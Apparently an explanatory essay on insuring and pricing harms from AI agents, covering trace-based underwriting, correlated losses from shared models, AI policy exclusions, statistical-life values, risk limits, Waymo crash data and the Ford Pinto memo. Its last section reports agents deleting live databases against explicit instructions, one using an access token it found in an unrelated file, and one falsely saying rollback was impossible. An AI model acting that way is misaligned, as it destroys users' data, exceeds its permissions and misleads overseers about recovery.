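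Prevention can be a much better purchase than insurance. Good backups would cost $20,000 a year and reduce the loss from each deletion to $300,000, which is less than the deductible, so the company would hardly need the policy. Having an engineer approve database operations would cost $25,000 a year. If this halved the number of deletions and the insurer believed it, the premium would fall by about $207,000.

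The wording of the deductible can matter as much as its size. Stewarts points out that thousands of agent actions might count as one event, several events, or a series with one cause. Suppose the policy also covered wrong refunds, with a $500,000 deductible per event, and a faulty update caused 20,000 wrong refunds of $40 each. The insurer would owe $300,000 if the update counted as one event, but nothing if each refund counted as a separate event.

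### Pricing from an agent's logs

An insurer normally estimates the expected loss from years of claims, but no such record exists for agents. Xu and colleagues propose using *traces*, the logs of what an agent did, instead. They call their method trace-economic underwriting, where underwriting means deciding whether to insure a risk and at what price.

Their method prices one customer's task at a time. It first uses fixed rules to classify each action in the trace as, for example, reading, writing or deleting. It then scores each action on how hard it is to reverse, how much it affects, how uncertain the agent was, how early in the task it came, and how clearly the log links any harm to the agent. The irreversibility score multiplies the others, so an action that only reads data adds no risk. Finally, the method combines the trace's overall score with the value of the customer's assets and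 the terms of the policy to get an expected insured loss.

In their constructed example, a coding agent updates a live database with $29,200 at stake and a 22 per cent chance of a loss. The expected loss is $6,453 and the CVaR is about $18,327. With θ at 0.05, λ at 0.3 and a $50 administration charge, the premium is $12,324, or 42 per cent of the amount at stake. At that price, the customer should probably have the agent test the update on a copy first, which the agent in the example did not do.

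Xu and colleagues tested their prices on a synthetic portfolio of 25,000 tasks. The customers ranged from firms that only looked up documents to firms that ran financial operations. A single price for every customer missed the expected loss by $17,700 per task on average, while prices based on traces missed it by $569. The single price overcharged low-risk customers by $17,000 to $20,000 per task and undercharged some that ran financial operations by up to $55,000. In a real market, this would lead to what economists call adverse selection. The overcharged customers would leave, and the remaining customers would be riskier on average, so the insurer would have to raise the price and would lose still more of its safer customers.

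The $569 figure is weak evidence about real agents. The simulation generated each task's trace from a hidden failure probability plus some random noise, so the traces were bound to be informative. On 5,000 real coding runs, the same risk score was higher for the more dangerous of two runs only about 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

Xu and colleagues also had an expert check suggested labels for 300 real coding traces. The expert accepted 295 unchanged, which is some evidence that the rules are sensible. But people tend to agree with labels they are shown, and the audit did not test whether the dollar amounts were right.

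Their most useful result is that, on 1,000 real coding traces, triggering a review or a sandbox before risky actions cut CVaR₉₅ by 72 per cent, to about $3,100. This control was triggered on 18.8 per cent of tasks. A simpler rule covering every deletion, database action and financial action was triggered on 25.7 per cent of tasks and left a CVaR₉₅ of about $5,000. Accurate pricing had no effect on the worst losses, because a premium moves a loss to the insurer without preventing it.

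The 72 per cent figure depends on an assumption about how much loss each intervention avoids. In Anthropic's test of manual approval, professional testers refused only 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands, so human reviews of real agents might prevent much less loss.

All these losses are modelled, not claims that an insurer has paid. The coding traces are real, but the dollar amounts are assumptions.

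The simulation by Xu and colleagues also suggests that premiums may have to be much higher than the $635,000 in the example. Premiums covered claims and costs in only 23.8 per cent of simulated periods with λ at 0.3, and in 79.8 per cent with λ at 1.0, though fewer customers bought cover at the higher value. At those values of λ, the refund company's premium would be about $1.04 million and $2.44 million, and the second is more than the policy could ever pay out. A real insurer can charge less than the simulation implies because it also has its own capital and reinsurance (insurance that insurers buy for themselves).

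### Why shared models defeat pooling

Suppose an insurer sells the $635,000 policy to 1,000 companies like the refund company, and their deletions are independent. It collects $635 million and expects about 181 claims, costing $363 million. The number of claims would usually be within about 25 of 181. The insurer's payments would exceed its premiums only if it received at least 318 claims, which would practically never happen.

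Suppose that all 1,000 companies use the same model, and that in one year out of 50 a faulty update makes every agent delete its database. Assume also that independent deletions are less frequent, so each company's chance of a claim is still 18 per cent a year. The formula still gives a premium of $635,000, because it is based on each customer's risk separately. But in the year of the faulty update, the insurer owes $2 billion and has collected $635 million in premiums.

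Adding customers does not solve this, because the variance of the average claim cannot fall below the limit that Xu and colleagues derived for shared events:

q(1 − q)d²

Here q, the chance of the faulty update, is 0.02, and d, the amount it adds to the average claim, is about $1.67 million. The standard deviation per customer therefore stays above $234,000 however many customers the insurer has. For 1,000 independent customers it would be about $24,000, and it would keep falling as more joined. Xu and colleagues also prove that a large insurer has at least a probability q of running out of money if its assets per customer are less than the average claim in a year with the faulty update. Doubling the number of customers would double the shortfall and leave that probability unchanged.

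The insurer could look for customers that use different models. If its 1,000 customers were split equally among three models with independent updates, the shortfall from one faulty update would fall from about $1.37 billion to $250 million. However, the chance of at least one faulty update in a year would rise from 2 to nearly 6 per cent. Insurers may struggle to spread the risk much further, because three providers account for over 80 per cent of deployments, according to Trout and colleagues. They recommend that, for now, insurers exclude losses from failures at a model provider. The refund company would then have no cover for a deletion caused by a faulty model update.

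Hallucinations and gradual declines in accuracy also cause losses, but insurers can pool these losses if they affect different customers at different times. Leung and colleagues consider only one of the hardest cases they examined, the concentration of models, to be a new problem for insurers.

### What insurers offered in late 2026

Few insurers sell policies written for AI, and their limits are modest. Since 2018, Munich Re has offered one that pays when a model performs below an agreed level. Its limits go up to $50 million, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a reprinted *Wall Street Journal* story from October 2026. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) in San Francisco covers up to $50 million per customer, and Armilla covers up to $25 million with backing from the Lloyd's of London market, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat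 from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. AIUC requires certification under its own safety standard, with outside evaluations every quarter. Any of these limits would be enough for a $3 million deletion, if the insurer accepted the agent and the policy covered that kind of loss.

Most companies rely on ordinary policies that do not mention AI, so the wording neither includes nor excludes the risk. Insurers call this silent cover. Rosanes, in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, reports AIUC's estimate that over 90 per cent of insurers' exposure to AI agents is silent. Hindustan Times gives a similar figure for AI risks and credits it to the insurance broker Aon. Aon staff helped to write AIUC's report, so the two figures may not be independent. AIUC also gains if companies decide they need specialist cover, although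 ordinary policies do lack clear wording on AI.

A company with silent cover may not find out whether its policy covers AI losses until it makes a claim. In February 2026, a Delaware judge ruled that more than 20 of Meta's insurers did not have to defend it against thousands of claims over social media addiction. CSIS wants regulators to set a deadline for insurers to say whether each type of policy covers AI, as Lloyd's did for cyber risk from 2019.

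Some insurers are clarifying their policies by excluding losses caused by AI. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard wording for much of the American market, introduced form CG 40 47 in January 2026. It lets an insurer exclude injury, property damage and advertising harm caused by generative AI from a company's general liability policy. More than 60 insurance groups have applied to use AI exclusions, and state regulators have approved over 80 per cent of requests. Insurers with approval might not use the exclusion. AIG, for example, adopts ISO's forms automatically and says it has no current plans to apply this one.

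The insurer W. R. Berkley proposed a broader exclusion for claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a company could lose its cover because of an accusation alone. ISO is also considering an exclusion for agents. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, told insurers in October that AI exclusions would be a "backward step" and that it would advise clients to look for cover elsewhere.

CG 40 47 would probably make little difference to the refund company, because general liability insurance mainly covers harm to other people and their property, and a deletion destroys the company's own records. The company's cyber policy matters more. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?*, leading cyber insurers now state that they cover security failures caused by AI. But insurers usually write cyber policies with intruders in mind, so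 a policy may not cover an agent that deletes records using its own valid password. This problem arose after a coding agent deleted databases at PocketOS, a software company, in April 2026.

Even if a cyber policy covers AI, it may have a *sublimit*, a lower cap on one type of loss. In an example from Infosecurity Magazine, a company with $5 million of cover could recover only $500,000 for an AI claim. With that sublimit, the refund company would bear at least $2.5 million of the loss from a deletion. CSIS reports that an AI extension from the insurer AXA XL excludes companies that use another company's AI service. If so, the extension would not help the refund company.

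Advertised cover can also be broader than the policy. Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, but had to rely mainly on insurers' public statements. They count a threat as covered if an insurer's product page names it, and warn that the outcome of an actual claim could differ. The refund company should therefore describe its own worst case to a broker, a deletion by an agent with valid access, and ask which clause would cover it.

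### Self-insurance by AI developers

The largest AI developers need far more cover than insurers will sell them. OpenAI reportedly had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks in October 2025, according to CSIS. Anthropic has agreed to pay $1.5 billion from its own funds to settle a copyright claim. George Lewin-Smith, head of the AI insurer Testudo, told the *Wall Street Journal* that cover in the billions doesn't exist.

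Both developers have reportedly considered a *captive*, an insurance company that a business owns and funds to insure itself. Unlike an accounting provision, a captive can buy reinsurance and makes the business set money aside in advance. But it only moves money within the group, so the parent company still bears the loss if the captive's money and reinsurance run out. CSIS notes that captives add no cover for the developers' customers. The refund company could still recover only what its contracts allow, which is often no more than a year's fees.

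### Whether test scores can replace claims

Trout and colleagues think that insurers could offer coverage limits in the billions by 2030 if they work together. Claims records would go out of date too quickly to support such limits, because the length of tasks that agents can complete doubles about every four months. They want insurers to test agents and use the scores to set prices, much as security testers probe a company's network before an insurer covers it. They also propose a shared incident database, models of large correlated losses, and continued monitoring after a customer buys a policy. Insurers have cooperated on safety before, for instance by founding Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to deal with the new hazards of electricity. The lead author works for AIUC, which already bases its business on this approach.

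Critics doubt that the scores predict claims. In Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage*, the insurance adviser Joerg Proeve writes that an insurer needs a measurement that tracks how often losses occur, relates to their cost and works across all the insurer's customers. He has not seen anyone publicly demonstrate such a measurement. An agent's score can change with the test, the evaluator, the version of the model and the business using it. He quotes the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re as saying that current evaluations "are not fit for that purpose".

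Proeve also objects that Armilla and AIUC evaluate the same systems they insure. An insurer that tests badly should lose money, which gives it a reason to test well. But other insurers back the policies that both firms arrange, so much of the cost of a bad evaluation may fall on those insurers.

On current evidence, the critics are right about prices for rare losses. The risk score from Xu and colleagues was only modestly better than guessing on real coding runs, and it ranked danger rather than predicting claims. Forecasts of rare model behaviours are often wrong by a factor of ten. The refund company's premium would be about $127,000 if the deletion rate were ten times lower, and about $2.28 million, more than the policy's limit, if it were ten times higher. An insurer that cannot tell these cases apart will probably charge too much or decline to insure.

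Scores might still help an insurer compare customers, and testing can reveal faults that a customer should fix before buying cover. But an agent's permissions are also useful to an insurer and easier to check. *Insurance of Agentic AI* (Zhu, 2026) argues that the main factors in the price should include the authority a company gives its agent and the approvals the company requires. The refund agent could cost its company $3 million by deleting the billing database, because it has write access. Removing that access would prevent the deletion, whatever the agent's test score.

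The insurer would have to check these answers itself. According to Proeve, cyber insurers used to ask applicants whether they required a second login step. Many said yes without having set it up properly, and insurers started verifying the answers only after a wave of ransomware attacks in 2020 and 2021. But an insurer that checks could face a claim if it finds a weakness and does nothing.

### The case for a public backstop

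If the same failure hit thousands of customers at once, the losses would be unaffordable even with better pricing. CSIS therefore wants Congress to prepare a federal backstop, in which the government pays for AI losses above a certain size. Its model is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which made American nuclear power insurable. Each nuclear operator carries some insurance, the industry shares the cost of a larger loss, and the government backs both. For AI, CSIS cites a sketch by Trout and colleagues with roughly $500 million in private cover, then an industry-funded pool in the low tens of billions. Trout and colleagues suggest that some of the capital could also come from a mutual insurer owned by AI developers, or from bonds whose investors lose money after a catastrophe.

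The nuclear model would be hard to apply to AI. The United States has about a hundred commercial reactors at known sites, so the government can tell when one has had an accident. A faulty AI model could cause losses in thousands of companies, each of which might have made its own mistakes. Lawmakers would have to define which failures count and who decides. CSIS points to a dispute of about $1.4 billion between the drug company Merck and its insurers over whether a 2017 cyberattack counted as an act of war. They did not settle until January 2024. CSIS wants the government to collect incident data before it sets the size of a backstop.

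Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, two American scholars of insurance law, expect worries about insuring AI to prove "either exaggerated or unwarranted", because existing policies already pay some AI claims and they expect a specialist market to develop as it did for cyber risk. CSIS replies that if they are right, the backstop would never pay out and so would cost nothing. But a guarantee can lead developers and insurers to take more risk before anyone claims on it. CSIS itself cites a warning that America's terrorism insurance backstop works as a subsidy, and evidence that it has made policyholders less careful. Making developers and insurers pay the first layers of any loss would reduce this problem, but only if those layers are large enough to be a serious expense for them.

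A federal backstop would not pay for one company's $3 million deletion, but it could make insurers more willing to cover deletions caused by a faulty model update. Even so, the $2 billion that the insurer owed to 1,000 customers would be well within the proposed industry pool's capacity. For a loss of that size, the refund company would depend on developers and insurers agreeing to fund the pool, and the federal guarantee might never be used.

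## Harms that money does not measure

The refund agent discloses another customer's records about ten times a year, and the company budgets $5,000 for each disclosure. At most $500 of that goes to the customer whose records the agent disclosed. The company budgets the same amount whether that customer hardly cares or has to move house.

Other harms can also cost the company nothing. An agent might wrongly refuse refunds more often to people who write in a second language. Each unchallenged refusal saves the company a little money, so discrimination could appear in its budget as a saving. If the agent gives a woman's new address to a violent former partner and he injures or kills her, the company pays only if somebody traces the leak and wins a claim. She may not be a customer. If her address is in the records only because a friend once sent her a present, she gained nothing from the agent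 and never agreed to the risk.

An organisation can put a price on such harms, count them in a separate budget, or set a limit on risk that it will not exceed for any saving.

### Putting a price on the harm

Governments price deaths with the *value of a statistical life*, the total that a group of people would pay for small reductions in risk that add up to one fewer expected death. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to lower their chance of dying by 1 in 100,000, the value is $14.2 million. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently gives this figure for analyses with a base year of 2025. The department has raised it from $9.1 million for 2012 as prices and incomes have grown. The figure measures what people will pay to avoid small risks, so it is not the amount a person would accept in exchange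 for certain death.

Suppose that 25 of the refund company's 400,000 customers are hiding from a violent former partner. About once in four years, one of these partners poses as the customer and gets the address from the agent, and one such disclosure in 50 leads to a death. The expected yearly harm from these deaths is:

0.25 disclosures × 1/50 × $14.2 million = $71,000

This leaves out the distress and disruption that disclosures cause without killing anyone. The company could price those from court awards in similar cases. At the $15,000 per customer assumed earlier, ten disclosures do $150,000 of harm. Some laws instead set a fixed sum per person affected, called statutory damages, so that victims do not have to prove how much they lost. If that sum were $750, the same ten disclosures would come to $7,500, one-twentieth as much.

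Using the court awards and adding the company's own costs, the total is:

$50,000 + $150,000 + $71,000 = $271,000

Every number in that sum is debatable, but a harm without a price tends to be left out of the decision. In January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) stopped putting a money value on the deaths and illnesses that its limits on fine particles and ozone prevent, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health* (2026). Newsday quotes W. Kip Viscusi, a law professor who helped develop the government's method of pricing health risks, as calling the change "unprecedented". The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) explains that the EPA thought the money values implied more certainty than it had, and that it will still quantify the cuts in emissions. The uncertainty is real, but if the costs to industry stay in dollars and the lives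 saved do not, anyone comparing the two in dollars will count those lives as zero. The EPA could have published a wide range of values instead.

A total in dollars does not limit how much risk one person may have to bear. Each of the 25 customers has a 1 in 5,000 chance a year of dying because of the agent, but the $71,000 is less than 5 per cent of the $1.5 million the agent saves. The figure would be the same if the total risk were spread over all 400,000 customers. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published in 2001 by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, makes this criticism of cost-benefit tests. It adds that some people consider certain hazards morally unacceptable, whatever the balance of costs and benefits.

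### Counting people instead of dollars

An organisation can measure a harm in its natural unit, such as people exposed or people injured, and set an error budget in that unit. The refund company's budget of five disclosures a quarter is a simple example. But it counts incidents, so a message that revealed a file on 500 customers would use no more of the budget than a message that revealed one person's shoe size. Counting people instead would account for how many were affected, and a separate allowance for home addresses would help account for how sensitive the information was.

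The company could base its allowance on how often its staff disclosed records before it had an agent. They did so about 20 times a year, so the company might accept at most 20 people exposed.

Counts can also show who bears the harm. If the agent wrongly refuses 1 per cent of refund requests, and a fifth of requests come from people writing in a second language, it could be wrongly refusing 3 per cent of their requests and 0.5 per cent of everyone else's. A budget with a separate line for each group would show this difference, which the company's accounts and overall error rate would not.

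With natural units, nobody has to defend a price for a life or a secret. An auditor can also check a count of people more easily than an estimate of their suffering. But the board cannot tell from the count how much to spend on lowering it. A check that costs $100,000 and spares five people from exposure costs $20,000 per person. A board that buys this check and refuses another at $30,000 per person has put a price on exposure somewhere between those figures without discussing it. The UK government's *Managing risks to the public* recommends comparing costs with benefits openly, because resources are limited, and finding out what the public is worried about and why.

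### Setting limits that no saving can override

HSE sorts risks into three regions: unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable. For risks of death, it suggests these boundaries:

| Who is at risk | Boundary, per year |
|---|---|
| A worker | Unacceptable above 1 in 1,000 |
| A member of the public, where the risk serves "the wider interest of society" | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 |
| Either | Broadly acceptable below 1 in 1 million |
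| 50 or more people in one accident at a major industrial site | Intolerable above 1 in 5,000 |

The operator must reduce a risk in the unacceptable region or stop the activity, whatever its benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons to continue. The operator must make a risk in the tolerable region "as low as reasonably practicable", which can mean adding precautions until their cost is grossly disproportionate to the harm they would prevent. This goes further than the marginal-cost rule, under which the operator stops when the next dollar spent avoids less than a dollar of loss. Below 1 in 1 million, HSE would not usually ask for further action unless a reasonably practicable measure is available.

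The 25 customers in hiding each have a 1 in 100 chance a year that the agent reveals their address to the former partner, and a 1 in 50 chance of dying if it does. Their risk of 1 in 5,000 is twice HSE's limit for the public. Averaged over all 400,000 customers, the risk would be 1 in 80 million, which looks negligible, so the company has to start from the people most at risk. (HSE wrote its numbers for deaths from work activities and has none for a loss of privacy. Using them for an agent's disclosures is an analogy.)

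HSE bases such limits on the idea that everyone has an unconditional right to a certain level of protection. Under a limit, the savings from a million refunds cannot outweigh the danger to 25 people. HSE also gives the main objection, that regulators who apply limits often base decisions on unrealistic worst cases, and so overestimate risks and impose disproportionate costs. The refund company would have this problem, because the 1 in 50 figure is a guess. By the 3/n rule, showing that the risk is below 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 person-years without a death, or 1,200 years for 25 people.

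Companies may also treat a limit as a target. HSE calls its numbers guidelines and says they "rarely bite" because most British industries do much better. In 1999/2000 the death rate in construction was 1 in 21,438, less than a twentieth of the limit for workers. HSE therefore expects companies to follow good practice whatever their estimated risk. In *Risk tolerability targets*, the safety consultants Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues call such targets "misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied". In 2025 HSE said it was moving the framework to new web pages and did not intend to change its principles.

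### How the verdicts differ

Suppose that a stricter identity check would stop all ten disclosures. Whether the company should buy it depends on the method:

| Basis for the decision | Check costs $200,000 a year | Check costs $300,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
| Company's own costs of $50,000 | Refuse | Refuse |
| Priced harm of $271,000 | Buy | Refuse |
| Budget of 20 people exposed a year | Not required | Not required |
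| Limit of 1 in 10,000 on anyone's risk of death | Buy | Buy |

The verdicts depend on the facts as well as the method. If no customer were in hiding, the priced harm would fall to $200,000 and the limit on deaths would not apply. If the staff had exposed only five people a year, the agent would exceed a budget based on the staff's record.

These approaches can be used together, and HSE's own framework combines a limit with a comparison of costs and benefits. The refund company could do the same. It might first let any customer block the agent from ever seeing an address, which would protect those of the 25 who used the option, at little cost. It could then use prices to decide how much to spend on preventing the remaining disclosures, and count the people affected to notice if the number rises.

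### Driverless cars

People already allow driverless cars on public roads, knowing that the cars will be involved in some injuries. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, and it publishes a comparison with human drivers.

Waymo counts all crashes, regardless of fault, that it must report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. For human drivers, it uses police-reported crashes and miles driven in the same areas, leaving out freeways. It gives more weight to the districts where its own cars drive most, because dense parts of a city have more crashes. It also raises the human figure for injury crashes, because NHTSA estimates that people do not report 32 per cent of them to the police.

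| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |

Waymo's cars were in about 180 injury crashes, although the company estimates that average human drivers would have had 841 more over the same distance.

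Waymo has an interest in these results, but an outside study reached similar ones. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes research by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety on about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The researchers removed duplicate reports and judged which of the remaining crashes an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. Waymo had 68 per cent fewer of these than human drivers, and 81 per cent fewer injury crashes. The difference varied by city, from 76 per cent fewer in Phoenix to 4 per cent more in Austin, where the sample was small. The study still relies on mileage that Waymo chose to publish. Other companies do not publish theirs, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates.

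The human average includes drunk drivers and old cars, which makes it easier to beat. Vehicle age seems to explain little of the gap between Waymo's cars and human drivers. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, in which its cars had 92 per cent fewer injury claims than human-driven vehicles overall and 90 per cent fewer than those from model years 2018 to 2021.

Waymo does not report deaths separately because it has not driven far enough for a reliable comparison. Each year, Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles and about 40,000 people die on the roads, so human drivers would average three or four deaths over the distance Waymo has driven. Even if Waymo halved that number, the difference could easily be due to chance.

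The American average is also a fairly low standard. In a country of about 340 million people, 40,000 deaths a year is a risk of roughly 1 in 8,500, which is above HSE's limit for the public. HSE's limit may not be the right comparison, because people choose to travel by road, but a car that matched this average would still be dangerous.

### Why a better average may not be enough

The engineer Philip Koopman says in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* that driverless cars should be at least as safe as human drivers on average, but that this is only the minimum. He imagines a country where every car is driverless and road deaths have fallen from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but all 10,000 victims are children on marked crossings in school zones, hit by speeding cars that ran a red light. He doubts that anyone would consider this acceptable, even though it saves 30,000 lives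 a year.

His other example is about who bears the risk. If robotaxis were perfectly safe for passengers but tripled the risk to pedestrians, pedestrian deaths would rise from about 7,500 to 22,600 a year. Total deaths would still fall, but people who could not afford the taxis would be in much more danger than before.

Koopman would replace the single average with several thresholds. A driverless car should be no worse than human drivers overall, should not noticeably raise the risk for any identifiable group, and should not break road rules without good reason. Doing better on one threshold would not make up for failing another. Once a car meets them all, Koopman sees no reason to hold it back until it is perfect.

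Waymo's results show no sign of the shift Koopman describes, at least for broad groups. Injury crashes were 93 per cent lower for pedestrians, 86 per cent lower for cyclists and 82 per cent lower for motorcyclists. Waymo publishes the same comparison for each city, but a citywide rate could still fail to reveal a problem near schools. Koopman also counts driving past a stopped school bus or blocking a fire engine as a safety failure, and neither appears in an injury rate unless someone gets hurt.

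Looking for such patterns requires rates for each type of crash. Waymo's rate of injury crashes in which one vehicle ran into the back of another was 48 per cent lower than that of human drivers. These crashes still made up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth for human drivers, but only because its rates for other types were even further below those of human drivers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares only shares, so it can cover every company that reports to NHTSA without needing mileage, but it cannot show whether any type of crash has become more common.

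Koopman's imagined fleet is a hard case for his view, since rejecting it in favour of human drivers would mean 30,000 more deaths a year. Much of his argument is a prediction about headlines and public anger, and he may be right about those. Britain began licensing providers of adventure activities after four young people died on a canoeing trip in 1993, although the past death rate was low. But public anger doesn't show that the fleet's 10,000 deaths are worse than the 40,000 with human drivers. A better reason to reject the fleet is that its fault is identifiable. Engineers could presumably stop the cars from running red lights near schools, so nobody has to choose between that fleet and human drivers. If no fix existed, his thresholds would be much harder to defend.

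He also worries that cheap robotaxis will increase traffic and draw passengers from buses and trains. Waymo replies that total driving would have to rise by over 80 per cent to cancel out its safety benefit. On Waymo's own figures, driving would have to rise much more than that, because the human injury rate is more than five times Waymo's. But for passengers who would otherwise have taken a train, Waymo's injury rate should be compared with the train's, not with a human driver's.

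### What the Ford Pinto memo was for

The best-known case of a company pricing deaths is the Ford Pinto, a small 1970s car whose fuel tank could leak and burn in a rear-end collision. In the popular version, Ford calculated that an $11 repair to each car would cost more than the burn victims were worth, and left the car as it was. Even *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, a law review article by MacCoun, tells the story roughly this way.

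Ford's memo was about something else. Its safety staff wrote it in 1973 for NHTSA, to support Ford's objection to stricter rules on fuel systems. The memo dealt with fuel leaks when vehicles roll over, not with rear-end collisions. It covered 11 million cars and 1.5 million light trucks from all manufacturers, and estimated the cost of deaths to society instead of Ford's legal bills. Mother Jones (1977) reproduced the calculation:

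| | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 180 deaths × $200,000 + 180 serious burns × $67,000 + 2,100 vehicles × $700 | $49.5 million |
| Costs | 12.5 million vehicles × $11 | $137 million |

The $200,000 came from NHTSA's estimates and consisted mostly of lost productivity. It measured what the economy lost when someone died, not what people would pay to avoid dying. The benefits would have matched the costs at about $690,000 per death, or about $5 million today, since prices have risen roughly sevenfold. The current official value is $14.2 million, so the same calculation with that value would have supported the rule that Ford opposed.

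The rollover memo is poor evidence of what Ford knew about the Pinto's fuel tank, but that does not clear the company. In 1980 the law professor Richard Epstein recounted the accusations against Ford, including that it had found the rear of a prototype vulnerable at 18 to 20 miles an hour in its own tests. An Indiana jury acquitted Ford of criminal charges that year.

### How mock jurors treat a company that priced a risk

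In 1999 a Los Angeles jury ordered General Motors to pay $4.8 billion in punitive damages after a fire severely burned the passengers of a Chevrolet Malibu. Punitive damages are meant to punish the defendant and are added to any compensation for the victim. According to Viscusi, the jury made the award partly because General Motors had analysed the risk of such fires and the cost of changing the design.

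In *Corporate Risk Analysis*, Viscusi (2000) asked almost 500 people eligible for jury service to consider a car accident. In some versions, the company had compared the risk with the cost of a safer design. Jurors awarded punitive damages more often against companies that had made this comparison, even when the analysis was sound. They also penalised a company more heavily when it had used a higher value of life, as government agencies do. *Corporate Risk Analysis* attributes these heavier penalties to anchoring, in which people who have seen a large number settle on a larger one themselves.

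Jurors could reasonably see the analysis as proof of indifference. A company that priced the danger knew people would burn and went ahead, while one that never studied it may not have known. Most people treat knowingly accepted harm as worse than harm from ignorance, and the law often treats it that way too. On this reading, jurors punish the company for deciding to go ahead, and the analysis is only evidence of that decision.

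The result for the value of life is harder to explain this way. A company that values a life at several million dollars shows more concern for victims than one that uses a few hundred thousand, and will pay for more safety improvements. If jurors were punishing only indifference, the company with the higher value should have received the smaller penalty. The experiments therefore suggest that jurors punish careful analysis to some extent, even if they mean to punish indifference.

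Real trials may go differently, because the participants judged a short scenario individually, whereas real jurors hear weeks of evidence and argue with each other. Lempert's *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards* disputes related research by Viscusi and Reid Hastie, who concluded that jurors set punitive damages badly because they cannot set aside hindsight. Judges may also correct some of the errors. In Viscusi's *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts*, a sample of state judges made fewer mistakes than the mock jurors and were less inclined to expect zero risk.

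If companies expect to be punished for written analysis, they have a reason to stop writing it. The refund company would then probably never find out that 25 of its customers are at serious risk, and would leave them unprotected. But it has some control over how its analysis looks, and in a later experiment, Viscusi (2002), in *Punitive Damages*, found that awards varied with how the company's economic analysis was presented at trial. A file that shows only expected deaths valued at $71,000 and a refusal to pay for a $300,000 check would look terrible in court. The company would be easier to defend, and its customers safer, if it protected the 25 first, used prices only for the remaining risks, and recorded this in the file.

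## Harms that cannot be undone

How recoverable a harm is depends on what the organisation can restore, how fast and at what cost. If an agent gives a customer's address to her violent former partner, nobody can make him forget it, or bring her back if he uses it to find and kill her. By contrast, the owner of a deleted database may be able to get it back if another copy exists.

In engineering, the *recovery point* is the moment to which a backup returns the data, and the *recovery time* is how long the restoration takes. If the refund company backs up its billing database every midnight and the agent deletes the database at six in the evening, the company loses 18 hours of records. If staff need four days to restore the backup, customers wait four days for correct bills.

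### Three deletions

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. According to SaaStr, the agent deleted a live database of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies, although Lemkin had told it to stop making changes, with 11 warnings in capital letters. Replit used one database for both testing and live data, so the agent's experiments could damage real records. The agent told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version and that a rollback, a return to an earlier saved state, was impossible. Lemkin tried one anyway and it worked, according to his posts of 18 July, which LatestLY (2025) reproduces. If he had believed the agent, he might have given up data he could still restore.

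PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage their bookings. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, its founder, Crane, describes how a coding agent deleted the company's live database on Friday 24 April 2026. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment when it ran into a login problem. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held the database at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company. The deletion took nine seconds and also removed the backups, because Railway kept them on the same volume. The newest copy Crane could reach was three months old. On Saturday morning, drivers arrived to collect cars, but the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

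More than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane still did not know whether Railway could recover the data. Railway did recover it, as Crane confirmed in a 27 April post quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). According to Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the deletion had made the ordinary backups look unavailable, and Railway keeps disaster backups at another site for every customer.

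Railway's customers could not have counted on this. Eleven days earlier, in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee had told another customer that the same kind of deletion was immediate and permanent. Crane had complained in public and named Railway's chief executive, which may have helped his case.

Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, had a similar problem in February 2026 with OpenClaw, an open-source agent running on her Mac mini. She asked it to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to. According to her explanation, reproduced in Willison (2026), the same instructions had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger *compaction*, in which an agent shortens its record of the conversation to make room. Compaction removed the instruction to wait. Yue's messages telling the agent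 to stop had no effect, so she ran to the computer.

Goldman (2026) reports that the agent deleted Yue's entire inbox, but the commands in Yue's screenshot targeted older emails that were not on a list of ones to keep. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* quotes the agent as replying that it had "bulk-trashed and archived" hundreds of emails. If that reply was accurate, Yue could probably have restored them herself, because Gmail keeps deleted messages for 30 days, according to Google's *Delete or recover Gmail messages*.

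PocketOS suffered the most of the three, although it also got its data back. Recovery took about three days, and much of the harm during that time fell on rental firms that had never used the agent.

### How many actions are irreversible

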